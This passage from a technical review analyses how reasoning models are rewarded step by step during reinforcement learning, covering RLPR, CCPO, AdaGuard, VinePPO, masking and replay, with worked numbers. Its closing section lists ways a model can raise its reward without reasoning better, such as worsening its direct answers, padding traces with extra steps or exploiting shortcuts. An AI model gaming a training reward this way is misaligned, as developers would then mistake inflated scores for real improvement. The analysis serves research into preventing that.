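In pairwise comparisons, human readers preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans to chapters from untrained models and from a model fine-tuned on the real chapters, on almost all criteria. These comparisons support the method as a whole, but they don't show whether a reward based only on perplexity with the plan would have done as well. The scoring model is frozen, which prevents training from raising the reward by making the prediction without a plan worse.

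RLPR applies a similar idea to questions with free-form reference answers, such as those in science, law or business. The model writes eight responses to a question, each with a trace and an answer. The software cuts out the model's own answer, puts the reference answer in its place, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of it. The reward is

r = clip(mean probability with the trace − mean probability without it, 0, 1)

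The more obvious score would be the product of the token probabilities, which is the probability of the whole reference answer. Yu and colleagues use an example with three tokens to explain why they chose the mean instead:

| Token probabilities | Product | Cube root of the product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.18 | 0.537 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0315 | 0.32 | 0.550 |

The two rows differ only in the first token, which the model may find unlikely because it would have used a synonym. The product changes fivefold, and its cube root, which adjusts for length, still changes a lot, while the mean changes by only 0.013. Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one such token, so the problem grows with length. In the ablation, replacing the mean with the product lowered the score from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva. Both product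 scores are below the model's scores before any training (41.4% and 37.6%).

The mean has its own weakness, which is that most of it can come from predictable wording. Suppose a reference answer has ten tokens, and the model predicts nine of them with probability 0.95 regardless of the trace. Only the tenth, a number, depends on the reasoning. Its probability is 0.01 after a bad trace and 0.90 after a good one. Going from the bad trace to the good one raises the mean from 0.856 to 0.945 and the product from 0.006 to 0.567.

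Yu and colleagues subtract the score without a trace to remove this kind of bias, which comes from the question and the reference answer rather than the reasoning. This works, but subtracting a group mean would also work, because the predictable wording adds equally to the scores of all eight responses.

They trained on 77,000 questions, after removing all the mathematics. RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%. Using a rule-based answer checker as the reward on the same questions gave 52.6%. RLPR's lead over the checker was larger on Llama 3.1 8B (42.3% against 38.5%) and smaller on Gemma 2 2B (26.0% against 25.3%).

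RLPR probably gains from scoring free-form answers more accurately than rules do, since rules often reject a right answer in unfamiliar wording. Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 100 questions, half of them mathematical, and measured how often each reward ranked a right response above a wrong one for the same question. On the general questions, the rule-based checker ranked the right response higher 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and a model trained specially to check answers did so 69% of the time. Answer probabilities did better than either, even when they came from a model with only half a billion parameters. The test doesn't measure the effect of the subtraction, which leaves the order of responses to the same question unchanged.

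With the rule-based checker, the model scored 52.2% on TheoremQA and 54.9% on Minerva. RLPR scored about the same without the subtraction and clipping, so its whole lead on these benchmarks depends on that combined step. But RLPR also loses most of its lead without the filter that removes questions whose rewards vary little, scoring 52.5% and 55.1%.

The differences could also be due to chance. Yu and colleagues used 747 questions from TheoremQA and averaged two runs, so each score has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.8 points. The 2.7-point drop without the subtraction and clipping suggests that they help, and the drop on Minerva is some further evidence, but one training run of each kind isn't enough to be sure.

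Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *P2S* that RLPR rewards only the final effect on the answer, so it may reinforce flawed shortcuts. They add a reward for the opening parts of a trace, measured against the same text with those parts masked.

### Paying one model for helping another

For each question, CCPO samples four joint attempts by the Thinker and the Solver, and four answers from the Solver alone. The Thinker's reward starts from D, the pair's result minus the result of the Solver alone. Li and colleagues standardise D using its running average and standard deviation σ, then apply the function tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. With right-or-wrong answers these steps change little, because D can only be 1, 0 or −1. If the running average is 0.02 and σ is 0.6, those three values become 0.93, −0.03 and −0.94, which are still almost evenly spaced.

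The Solver has a different reward. It combines the pair's standardised result with the standardised result of the Solver alone:

Solver's reward = g × pair + (1 − g) × alone, where g = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ/σ))

Here μ is the running average of D. The Solver's reward is meant to depend more on the pair's result when the Thinker has been useful. In practice g rises slowly, from 0.5 when the Thinker adds nothing to only 0.58 when μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.6.

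The baseline in the experiments is a shared reward, which gives both agents the pair's result. Each cell below shows accuracy with the shared reward, then with CCPO.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
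| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

CCPO also did worse on AIME 2025 in both cases with results, so it was ahead in 13 of 18 comparisons. The largest changes are the weakest evidence because they are on AMC23, which has only 40 questions. Qwen2.5-7B's fall of 12.5 points there is five questions, and the gains of 10 and 15 points are four and six. The gains on MATH500 are small, between 1.0 and 2.2 points, but all four models improved. Every figure comes from a single run.

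The pattern weakens under GSPO, an optimiser related to GRPO but applied to whole responses. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gained 1.4 points, but OLMo 3 7B fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Li and colleagues also tried a scheme with no counterfactual. The two agents rate themselves and each other, and these ratings adjust the shared reward. In ten comparisons under GSPO, this scheme beat CCPO three times, lost four times and tied three times.

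On average, subtracting a separately sampled answer doesn't change which reasoning the Thinker's update favours. The tanh compression also changes little, because the spacing after it is nearly even. That leaves at least two other differences between CCPO and the shared reward that could explain the gains.

Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three teams trained with CCPO and tested the Solver alone on MATH500. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 53.4% to 52.0% for Llama, and from 77.6% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. The Solvers use what the Thinkers write, but for the two larger models this adds only about 1.5 percentage points. The Qwen2.5-7B Solver alone even beat the full team trained on the shared reward, which scored 75.4%. So for this model, most of CCPO's advantage could come from a better Solver rather than a better Thinker.

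CCPO also uses more compute, since it needs twelve responses per question (four from the Thinker and eight from the Solver) and the shared reward needs eight. A fairer test would give the shared-reward team six pairs per question instead of four. A test of the subtraction itself would keep the Solver's reward the same in both runs.

### Deciding when to reason

AdaGuard lets the model skip reasoning, so R0 has a use here that it lacks in the other designs. The model receives a message and a list of policies, and gives a verdict of "violation" or "compliance" for each policy. In automatic mode, it first labels each policy as high or low difficulty for that message, then reasons about the high-difficulty ones and gives an immediate verdict on the rest. Kazemi Rad and colleagues at Capital One chose this design because most messages are clear-cut and reasoning about every policy is slow.

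Training starts with supervised examples and continues with GRPO. Whenever the model chooses to reason about a policy, the software also samples a verdict on the same policy with reasoning switched off. The score depends on both verdicts:

| With reasoning | Without reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong (reasoning fixed it) | +1.5 |
| wrong | right (reasoning broke it) | −1.25 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.75 |
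| right | right (reasoning was unnecessary) | +1.0 on hard policies, +0.8 on easy ones |

The "hard" and "easy" labels are assigned before training, based on how often three other models agreed on the verdict. If the model skips reasoning, it scores +1.0 for a right verdict and −0.5 for a wrong one.

The scores look as if they favour reasoning that fixes errors over reasoning that merely agrees with the direct verdict. On hard policies they don't, at least once the model has decided to reason. If the direct verdict was wrong, being right instead of wrong is worth 1.5 − (−0.75) = 2.25. If the direct verdict was right, it is worth 1.0 − (−1.25) = 2.25. All four scores fit one formula:

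score = 2.25 × R − 0.5 × R0 − 0.75

R0 therefore acts as an ordinary baseline here and doesn't favour one trace over another. On easy policies, the gap is 2.05 when the direct verdict was right, so the effect is also slight.

The scores matter more for the choice between reasoning and skipping. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues switched the counterfactual term off, they replaced the table with a flat rule: +1.0 for a right verdict, −1.0 for a wrong one after reasoning and −0.5 for a wrong one without it. The average gain from reasoning instead of skipping is then easy to compare:

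| Policy | Flat rule | Counterfactual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, right with or without reasoning | 0 | −0.20 |
| Hard, 80% right with reasoning and 70% without | +0.05 | +0.15 |

The counterfactual scores penalize reasoning where it is useless and reward it more where it helps. The flat rule does not penalize the model for reasoning about easy policies.

Another part of the reward pushes the model towards reasoning. It gives +1 whenever the model labels a policy as high difficulty and reasons about it in full. Skipping the reasoning gets +1 if the policy's label is easy and −1.5 if it is hard. A model that calls every policy difficult and reasons in full always gets +1, so the reward needs a penalty for unnecessary reasoning to discourage this.

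The ablation fits this account. Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained four versions of Gemma4-E4B, a small open model, from the same supervised checkpoint with the same data and settings. The other feature they varied was a quality judge, a larger language model that rates each trace. F1 combines the share of flagged violations that are real with the share of real violations that the model flags.

| Training reward | Policies reasoned about | F1 |
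|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | about 100% | about 80 |
| Quality judge only | about 100% | about 80 |
| Counterfactual scores only | 25% | 78.1 |
| Both | 37% | 80.0 |

Without the counterfactual scores, the model was reasoning about nearly every policy after about 60 training steps and never cut back. With them and the judge, it reached the same F1 while reasoning about just over a third of the policies. This is the clearest effect in any of the four papers, though it shows only that the model reasons less often, not that it reasons better.

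The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction, because it replaces the whole table of scores. The −0.20 on easy policies comes from the discount for unnecessary reasoning, and a simpler rule could reproduce it. Giving a reward of 0.8 to every right verdict that follows reasoning on an easy policy would impose the same penalty when the direct verdict is always right, and would need only the difficulty label. A run with that rule would show whether the extra sampled verdicts are worth their compute.

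The reasoning itself helped modestly. By the end of training, it turned a wrong direct verdict into a right one in about 23% of the cases where Gemma reasoned and a right one into a wrong one in 17%, an average contribution of about 0.06. For the second model, Nemotron-Nano-4B, the figures were 20% and 18%, a contribution of 0.02.

Across all the safety benchmarks, the Gemma version scored an F1 of 90.3 in automatic mode, 89.7 when it always reasoned and 89.3 when it never did. The average response took 7.5, 11.6 and 2.6 seconds, respectively. Reasoning helps most on hard policies, where it added 7 to 9 points for Gemma in the earlier stages of training.

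### Keeping good writing from paying for itself

The quality judge rates each trace from 1 to 5, and training multiplies the verdict's score by a number from 0.5 for the worst traces to 1.5 for the best. Applying this multiplier to every case would undo the penalty for unnecessary reasoning. A well-written but unneeded trace on an easy policy would score 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, more than the 1.0 for skipping correctly, so the model would learn to write polished reasoning for obvious cases.

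Kazemi Rad and colleagues therefore cap the multiplier at 1 whenever the direct verdict was also right. On an easy policy, the best unneeded trace then earns 0.8 and a poor one earns 0.4. For wrong verdicts, a similar rule lets poor reasoning multiply the penalty by up to 1.5 but doesn't let good writing reduce it.

| Case | Best trace | Worst trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +2.25 | +0.75 |
| Broken | −1.25 | −1.875 |
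| Wrong both ways | −0.75 | −1.125 |
| Unnecessary, hard policy | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Unnecessary, easy policy | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Skipped, right | +1.0 | +1.0 |

When the judge is used, R0 does affect which traces the model learns to write. Among traces that reach the right verdict on hard policies, the best gets 1.5 more reward than the worst if the direct verdict was wrong (so reasoning was needed), but only 0.5 more if the direct verdict was right.

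The cap works case by case, but it doesn't fully hold on average, because the direct verdict is a single sample. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on a hard policy with or without reasoning. The reasoning adds nothing, yet in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases it will happen to be right when the sampled direct verdict is wrong, and a well-written trace then collects 2.25. Its average score is

0.24 × 2.25 + 0.36 × 1.0 − 0.16 × 0.75 − 0.24 × 1.25 = 0.48

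Skipping averages 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so useless reasoning gets a higher reward as long as it reads well. On hard policies, this happens whenever accuracy is above a third and below 100%. On easy policies, it happens only between about 41% and 64%, and direct verdicts are usually more accurate than that, so the cap works in the cases it was meant for. On hard policies, averaging several direct verdicts or leaving the bonus for good writing out of the "fixed" case would remove most of the advantage of useless reasoning.

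## Crediting single steps inside a trace

Rewarding the whole trace gives every token the same credit, whether or not it helped. Step-level credit is meant to reward each step for what it added, which researchers measure in three ways.

*Replay* has the model finish the problem from just before the step and from just after it, many times from each point, and takes the difference between the two success rates. *Masking* blanks out the step, keeps the rest of the trace and measures how much the answer probability falls. *Running gain* adds the steps one at a time and measures how much each one raises the answer probability.

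The three can disagree widely. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 + 92, and a model writes three lines and answers 500. The numbers are invented, but they fit together:

| Step | Replay | Running gain | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First find 17 × 24, then add 92" | 80% → 80%: 0 | 0.10 → 0.10: 0 | 0.99 → 0.99: 0 |
| "17 × 24 = 408" | 80% → 95%: 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.70: 0.60 | 0.99 → 0.97: 0.02 |
| "408 + 92 = 500" | 95% → 100%: 0.05 | 0.70 → 0.99: 0.29 | 0.99 → 0.70: 0.29 |

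The multiplication earns 0.60 under running gain because the model can rarely answer without it. It earns 0.15 under replay because the model would usually have done the multiplication anyway. It earns almost nothing under masking because the next line still contains 408 and 500.

### Replay from a prefix

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, brought replay into the training of reasoning models. They started from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a second network to predict success from each point in the text. VinePPO replaces the network's predictions with observed results. At each boundary between steps, the software feeds the text so far back to the model, samples nine continuations and records the share that end in a right answer. If V is that share, the credit for a step is

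A = V(text up to and including the step) − V(text before the step)

and every token in the step gets this credit. The extra continuations serve only to estimate V, and the model doesn't train on them.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. It writes two traces that are the same until the last line, where one makes a mistake:

| | Restating the question | Key idea | Routine algebra | Last line | Total |
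|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V after the step | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 or 0 | |
| Credit in the right trace | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Credit in the wrong trace | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

With a group mean of 0.5, GRPO would give +0.5 to every step of the right trace and −0.5 to every step of the wrong one, including the key idea. Replay instead divides a single +0.5 or −0.5 among the steps of each trace. The step credits always sum to R minus the success rate at the start, because each V in between is added once and subtracted once. That starting rate is the model's usual accuracy with a trace, so replay compares a step with the model's ordinary reasoning, not with a direct answer.

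Replay leaves the average update unchanged, just as subtracting R0 did. The subtracted V depends only on text written before the step, so it is a valid baseline, and the other V is an average of outcomes that the step could have led to. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that this holds for any number of continuations. Replay does reduce noise, however. The key idea in the wrong trace gets +0.4 immediately, whereas under GRPO it gets −0.5, which updates from other traces have to offset.

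The experiments used two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on school and competition mathematics. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both kinds of problem, ahead of PPO and GRPO, and its lead was larger on the harder problems. VinePPO replaces only PPO's second network, so the comparison with PPO isolates the effect of better credit assignment.

The network accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes, but for most of the training it picked the best of five possible next steps little more often than chance. The researchers tested this by sampling the five steps from the same point and measuring each one's true success rate with 256 continuations. The critics in FLARE also predicted totals well but differences badly.

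Most steps in these experiments had a credit close to zero, but the model may still have needed them. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long multiplication that a model always gets right. Writing it doesn't raise the success rate, because the model would have written it in any continuation, yet the answer depends on it. Replay therefore measures whether a step got the model past a point where it often fails. This is useful for training, since the model has little to learn from a step it already takes reliably, but not for testing whether the answer relies on the trace.

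Bachmann and colleagues measured the success rate at points along correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems, sampling 128 continuations from each point. Depending on the model, the rate rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of solutions. Between 5% and 41% of solutions contained a sharp drop, often because the model had tried an approach that didn't work. In up to 20%, the rate stayed near zero until a sudden jump at the end, which usually meant the model had guessed. Replay reinforces only the lucky guess, while an outcome reward also reinforces every line before it.

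The success rate also depends on which model finishes the solution. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) likewise defines the reward for a step as the change in the chance of success, but measures it with a *prover*, a different model from the one in training. If the model in training fails from almost any point, a good step might raise its success rate only from 1% to 2%, but raise the rate of a prover that can build on the step from 30% to 60%. A prover that always succeeds wouldn't help, because every step would score zero. The method then trains a verifier to predict the change in the prover's success rate. Searching for solutions with these verifiers was over 8% more accurate than searching with verifiers that judge only the final answer, and needed 1.5 to 5 times less compute. The guarantee about the average update doesn't apply here, because the credit no longer measures the trained model's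 own chances.

### Noise in replayed credit

Replay is unbiased when the text contains everything that affects what follows, as Chen and colleagues showed for teams of agents. Their proof also requires fixing the number of continuations in advance, because someone who keeps sampling until a step looks good will overrate it.

They compare n alternative messages at the same point, using B continuations in total. If σ² is the variance of a single outcome, the noise in each message's credit has variance

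σ² × n² / (B × (n − 1))

With a success rate of 80%, σ² is 0.16. Four alternatives with four continuations each then give a variance of 0.053, or a standard deviation of 0.23. In six workflows with 2 to 10 messages, the measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the formula's value. The formula doesn't include the number of messages, but with a fixed budget, crediting twice as many messages leaves half the continuations for each and doubles the variance.

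Low noise doesn't make a ranking reliable if the alternatives hardly differ. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a team of two and 0.01 in a chain of ten. From the smaller team to the longer chain, the noise roughly doubled, while the true differences between messages shrank to a twenty-fifth. There was little to rank in the long chain because its first agent only restates the problem, as many steps in long reasoning traces do.

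VinePPO's before-and-after comparison is noisy too. With eight continuations on each side and a success rate of about 80%, the estimated credit has a standard deviation of 0.20, so a true credit of 0.05 can't be detected in any one trace. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 takes 128 continuations on each side. Training can still use the noisy values because their errors cancel over many traces. In VinePPO, accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine.

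Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes an easy mistake to make with replay. Suppose an agent fails because of its third step. Someone restarts it from before the first step, sees it succeed 60% of the time, and blames the first step, even though the restart also replaced the third step. Shah instead looks for the last point at which restarting still changes the result. Subtracting the success rates at neighbouring steps, as VinePPO does, also avoids the mistake, because the later steps are redrawn when estimating both rates.

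### Masking a span

Masking needs no new text, only one more pass over the trace for each span. Khandoga and colleagues find spans by pattern matching, which looks for equations, intermediate calculations and the ends of sentences. They replace up to ten spans per response, one at a time, with padding tokens of the same length. The importance of a span is

I = log P(answer | full trace) − log P(answer | trace with the span blanked out)

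The software rescales these scores within each response and turns them into weights between 0.5 and 4. Tokens outside the spans keep a weight of 1, and the answer itself gets 1.5. Each token's weight multiplies its usual advantage. The weights are always positive, so a harmful span in a correct response still becomes more likely, but more slowly.

The researchers added these weights to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and trained three small models on GSM8K for 500 steps, with three random seeds each. They included two controls, one with random weights and one with inverted weights, which were largest for the least important spans. The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 test problems. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

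| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 83.4% | 85.6% | 78.2% |
| DAPO with masking weights | 84.3% | 86.7% | 78.9% |
| Random weights | 82.5% | 85.8% | 78.1% |
| Inverted weights | 81.9% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| Gain from masking weights | +0.9 (p = 0.11) | +1.1 (p = 0.002) | +0.8 (p = 0.13) |
| Extra time per training step | 32% | 74% | 43% |

The gains were 10 to 14 more correct answers, and only Qwen2.5-3B's was statistically significant at the end of training. Averaged over the whole run, the gain was significant for both Qwen models but not for Llama. Inverted weights did worse than plain DAPO on all three models, which is some evidence that the importance scores contain information. Random weights made little difference, so the gain doesn't come simply from larger updates.

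Runs with masking weights reached DAPO's final accuracy after 100 to 225 steps, which Khandoga and colleagues say can make up for the extra time. But DAPO's average accuracy over the run was within 0.3 to 1.6 points of its final accuracy, and when learning curves are that flat, a one-point lead in accuracy looks like a large saving in steps.

The method didn't help with programming. On the MBPP+ benchmark, the best score was 53.7% with masking weights and 54.2% without. The researchers suggest that a program is right only if many parts are right at once, so no single span stands out. Their pattern matching also misses loops and conditions because it targets arithmetic.

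Masking a span measures its effect on the answer the response gave, whether right or wrong. This works for the weights, because a wrong response has a negative advantage, so training pushes hardest against the spans that led to the mistake. But it also means that the 481 spans (3.5% of the total) whose removal made the answer more likely were not necessarily harmful. Three quarters of them were in wrong responses, where they had made the wrong answer less likely. Only about 115 spans, or 0.8% of the total, had made a right answer less likely.

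One of the solutions that Khandoga and colleagues analyse shows how masking can mislead. The problem asks how many of 36 dishes Oliver can eat if he avoids mango, and the answer is 28. These are five of its nine lines, with their importance scores:

| Line | Score |
|---|---|
| Break down the problem step by step | 387 |
| Fresh mangoes: 1/6 × 36 = 6 dishes | 806 |
| Total mango: 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 dishes | 646 |
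| Final: 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 |
| Oliver can eat 28 dishes | 190 |

The calculation that produces the answer scores lowest of the nine lines. Khandoga and colleagues explain that it is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. A simpler reason is that the last two lines both contain 28, so blanking out either one leaves the answer in the other. The opening remark, which has no content, scores higher than both. Padding in the middle of a text probably disrupts the model whatever it replaces, and they note that such padding never appears in pretraining.

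Masking therefore understates any step whose result appears again later, such as "17 × 24 = 408" in the opening example. The score measures how much the finished trace depends on that line, but the model would not have written the next line without it. Replay avoids this by also discarding everything after the step, so the model has to continue without 408 and either works the number out again or fails.

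Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) argue in *RREDCoT* that masking weights are redundant. They found that the effect of leaving a segment out correlates strongly with the size of that segment's gradient, so ordinary training already gives larger updates to the segments whose removal has a larger effect. This could explain Khandoga and colleagues' results, since weights that agree with the gradient would add little and inverted weights would do harm by working against it. However, Li (2026) reports in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* that boosting the tokens that matter most to the outcome gives significant gains over GRPO, even with an estimate of importance that takes almost no compute.

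A method that takes even less computation is to tell the model whether its solution is right and see which tokens become more or less probable. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested this on 400 responses, scoring each once after a note praising it as correct and once after a note condemning it as wrong. If the shifts measured credit, the two notes should move a token in opposite directions. Among tokens that shifted noticeably both times, 91% to 96% moved the same way. The large shifts were on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", while numbers hardly moved. He and colleagues got better results than GRPO by giving the sensitive tokens less weight, whereas treating sensitivity as importance would mean giving them more.

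### Running gain

Running gain also works on the finished trace, but it uses only the text up to each step, so later lines can't reveal the answer. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) defines a step's information gain as the average rise in the log-probability of the right answer when that step is added. Steps with low gain tended to be those that human markers had labelled as wrong.

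*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) turns this into a reward. After each step, the software computes ℓ, the average log-probability per token of the reference answer. A step earns a reward only if it takes ℓ above its previous high:

reward = max(0, ℓ after the step − highest ℓ so far)

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | −3.0 | −2.5 | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
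| Plain gain | | +0.5 | −0.3 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| Reward for new highs | | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Step 3 earns 1.0 instead of 1.3 because 0.3 of its gain only undoes the loss from step 2. Otherwise, a model could earn more by making things worse and then better.

But training adds these rewards up, compares the totals within the group, and gives every token of a trace the same advantage. In the example the total is 1.5, which is the highest ℓ minus the starting ℓ. The starting ℓ is the same for every trace, so the method rewards a whole trace for the highest ℓ it reached. Step 4 gets as much credit as step 3, even though step 4 made the answer less likely. The paper reports better accuracy than GRPO, but its method also includes an outcome reward and supervised training on the model's own correct responses, either of which could have contributed.

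RREDCoT gives each segment of a trace its own share of the advantage. It cuts the trace at line breaks and similar markers, then merges neighbouring pieces until a fixed number remain. At each cut, it measures the probability of the reference answer and the probability of a written reference solution. A segment's share depends on how much it raises the two together.

The reference solution is used to help credit planning steps. A good plan may not let the model answer straight away, so plain running gain gives it no credit, but the plan can make the reference solution more likely. This works less well when a problem has several quite different solutions, since a trace that takes another valid route will get too little credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge this and assume such cases are rare in mathematics.

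They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and with RREDCoT, which took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. Accuracy on three years of the AIME was:

| | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |

RREDCoT beat GRPO on two of the three years of AIME problems, and by about two points on two other mathematics benchmarks. Each AIME score comes from 30 problems with eight responses each, so a lead of a few points could be chance. RREDCoT also seems to have scored whole traces by answer probability, while GRPO used a right-or-wrong check. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shares.

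Running gain suits agents that search for information, because each search adds something the model couldn't have written itself. If an agent's answer probability goes from 0.10 to 0.12 after one search and to 0.75 after the next, the second search gets almost all the credit. In *Self-induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and Han (2026) point out that rewards of this kind need a known answer or a reliable checker, and they propose a method for agents that have neither.

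### When two steps share the work

All these measures have trouble crediting single steps when the steps overlap or depend on each other. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time with neither of two calculations in its trace and 90% of the time with both, so together they add 60 percentage points. If the calculations fully overlap, either one is enough to reach 90%, but if each depends on the other, one alone leaves the rate at 30%.

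| Credit for first / second calculation | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| Order of appearance | 0.6 / 0 | 0 / 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 |

Leave-one-out credit, which masking approximates, is the gain lost when one calculation is removed and the other is kept. If either calculation is enough on its own, both get zero credit, as with the two routes to the key number in the running example. If both are needed, each gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the credits add up to twice the total gain.

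Running gain credits steps in the order they appear. The credits always add up to the right total, but each step's share depends on which calculation comes first.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a step's gain over every possible order. If either of two calculations is enough, the one being credited adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its share is 0.3. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) calls information about the answer *redundant* if the earlier text and the new step each provide it, and *synergistic* if only the two together do.

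Replay also follows the order of the text, but it accounts for what the model is likely to write next. Suppose the success rate is 90% with both calculations and 30% otherwise. The model writes the first calculation half the time, and after writing it, writes the second 80% of the time. The success rate after the first calculation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, and at the start it is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 54%. The first calculation therefore earns 0.24 and the second 0.12. The first would earn nothing under running gain, so replay is better at rewarding preparation that helps later.

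Shapley values treat overlapping steps most fairly, but they take a lot of computation because a trace of 20 steps has more than a million possible subsets. Deleting steps from the middle of a text also brings back the problem with masking. Shah reduces both problems by sampling a limited number of orders and having the model write replacement steps instead of deleting them. In a simulated failure that needed two of three steps to go wrong, this method gave the steps 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, for a total of 0.909, compared with an exact value of 0.91. The test shows that the calculation works when the causes are known, but not how many samples a real trace would need.

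### Testing cheaper credit against replay

Replay is unbiased, so it can serve as a reference for methods that use less compute. Chen and colleagues used it this way for messages between agents, comparing it with a learned critic and with *ablation*, which removes a message altogether.

The critic ranked messages far less accurately than replay did, and retraining it on two and four times as much data didn't close the gap. The confidence interval for the critic's correlation with the reference never extended above 0.45, while replay's started at 0.59. The critic was a small language model that read at most 1,024 tokens, so a larger one might do better.

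One ablation experiment deleted the first agent's message in a three-agent team on 150 problems and compared the success rate without it to the average over 16 runs with a message. In 52 of the problems, the later answers depended strongly on the message and some messages were better than others. On those problems, the average absolute difference between the two rates was 0.20, but the average signed difference was only +0.02 because increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. Some of the 0.20 is sampling noise, which could produce a difference of roughly 0.1 even with 16 runs on each side.

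This difference is the value of having any message at all. Ablation adds it to every credit at that point. It is as large as most real credits, so a developer comparing an early step with a late one could easily mistake it for a difference in quality.

### What replay costs

Suppose a trace has 20 steps of equal length, and the software samples eight continuations from the start of each, for a total of 160. The first eight are as long as the whole trace and the last eight are a twentieth as long, so the average continuation is just over half the length of the trace. The model therefore generates 84 times as much text as the original trace contains.

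That comes to 42,000 generated tokens for a 500-token solution and 1.9 million for a 23,000-token trace, the typical length for DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME. At 5,000 tokens a second, the speed Kazemnejad and colleagues give for a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, the short solution takes about 8 seconds and the long trace more than 6 minutes. Masking and running gain need about 20 extra passes over existing text.

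VinePPO slowed training by much less than a factor of 84, because its solutions were short and the model didn't train on the extra text. Each round took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of PPO's training time for the larger model and a third for the smaller, because it needed far fewer rounds.

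Crediting steps takes more compute when traces are long. Ielanskyi and colleagues used 100 GPU-hours to replay 30 AIME questions with up to 40 segments each. Stopping the continuations early would save compute, but they found that it cuts off many that would have reached the right answer. Using longer steps is a safer way to save compute. Dividing the trace into five steps instead of 20 reduces the extra text from 84 traces' worth to 24, but a good line and a bad one in the same step then get the same credit.

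A developer without enough compute to use replay throughout training can still use it to test a less demanding method before training with it. Replaying 100 solutions of 500 tokens, with 20 steps per solution and 128 continuations from each step, would take less than four GPU-hours at the same speed. That is enough to show whether masking or running gain ranks a particular model's steps in roughly the same order as replay.

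## How the score can rise without better reasoning

D is a difference, so it rises when direct answers get worse as well as when traces get better. Clipping, cutting traces short and rewarding single steps create other ways to raise the score without improving the reasoning. Researchers have seen some of these failures in training, while others are only inferred from the formulas.

| How the score rises | What allows it | Evidence |
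|---|---|---|
| Direct answers get worse | Training, selection or shared weights lower R0 | Observed in self-correction training |
| The trace states a guess | Answer probabilities, with the difference clipped at zero | Formula only |
| The trace withholds its result | R0 comes from a trace cut short | Formula only |
| The trace contains extra steps | Steps can earn a reward but not lose it | Observed with learned step scores; formula only for running gain |
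| A shortcut replaces the intended route | A pattern in the training tasks gives the answer away | Observed when optimising prompts |

### Worse direct answers

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with a trace and 60% without one, so D is 0.20. If better reasoning raises accuracy with a trace to 85%, D rises to 0.25. But if the reasoning stays the same and accuracy without a trace falls to 30%, D rises to 0.50.

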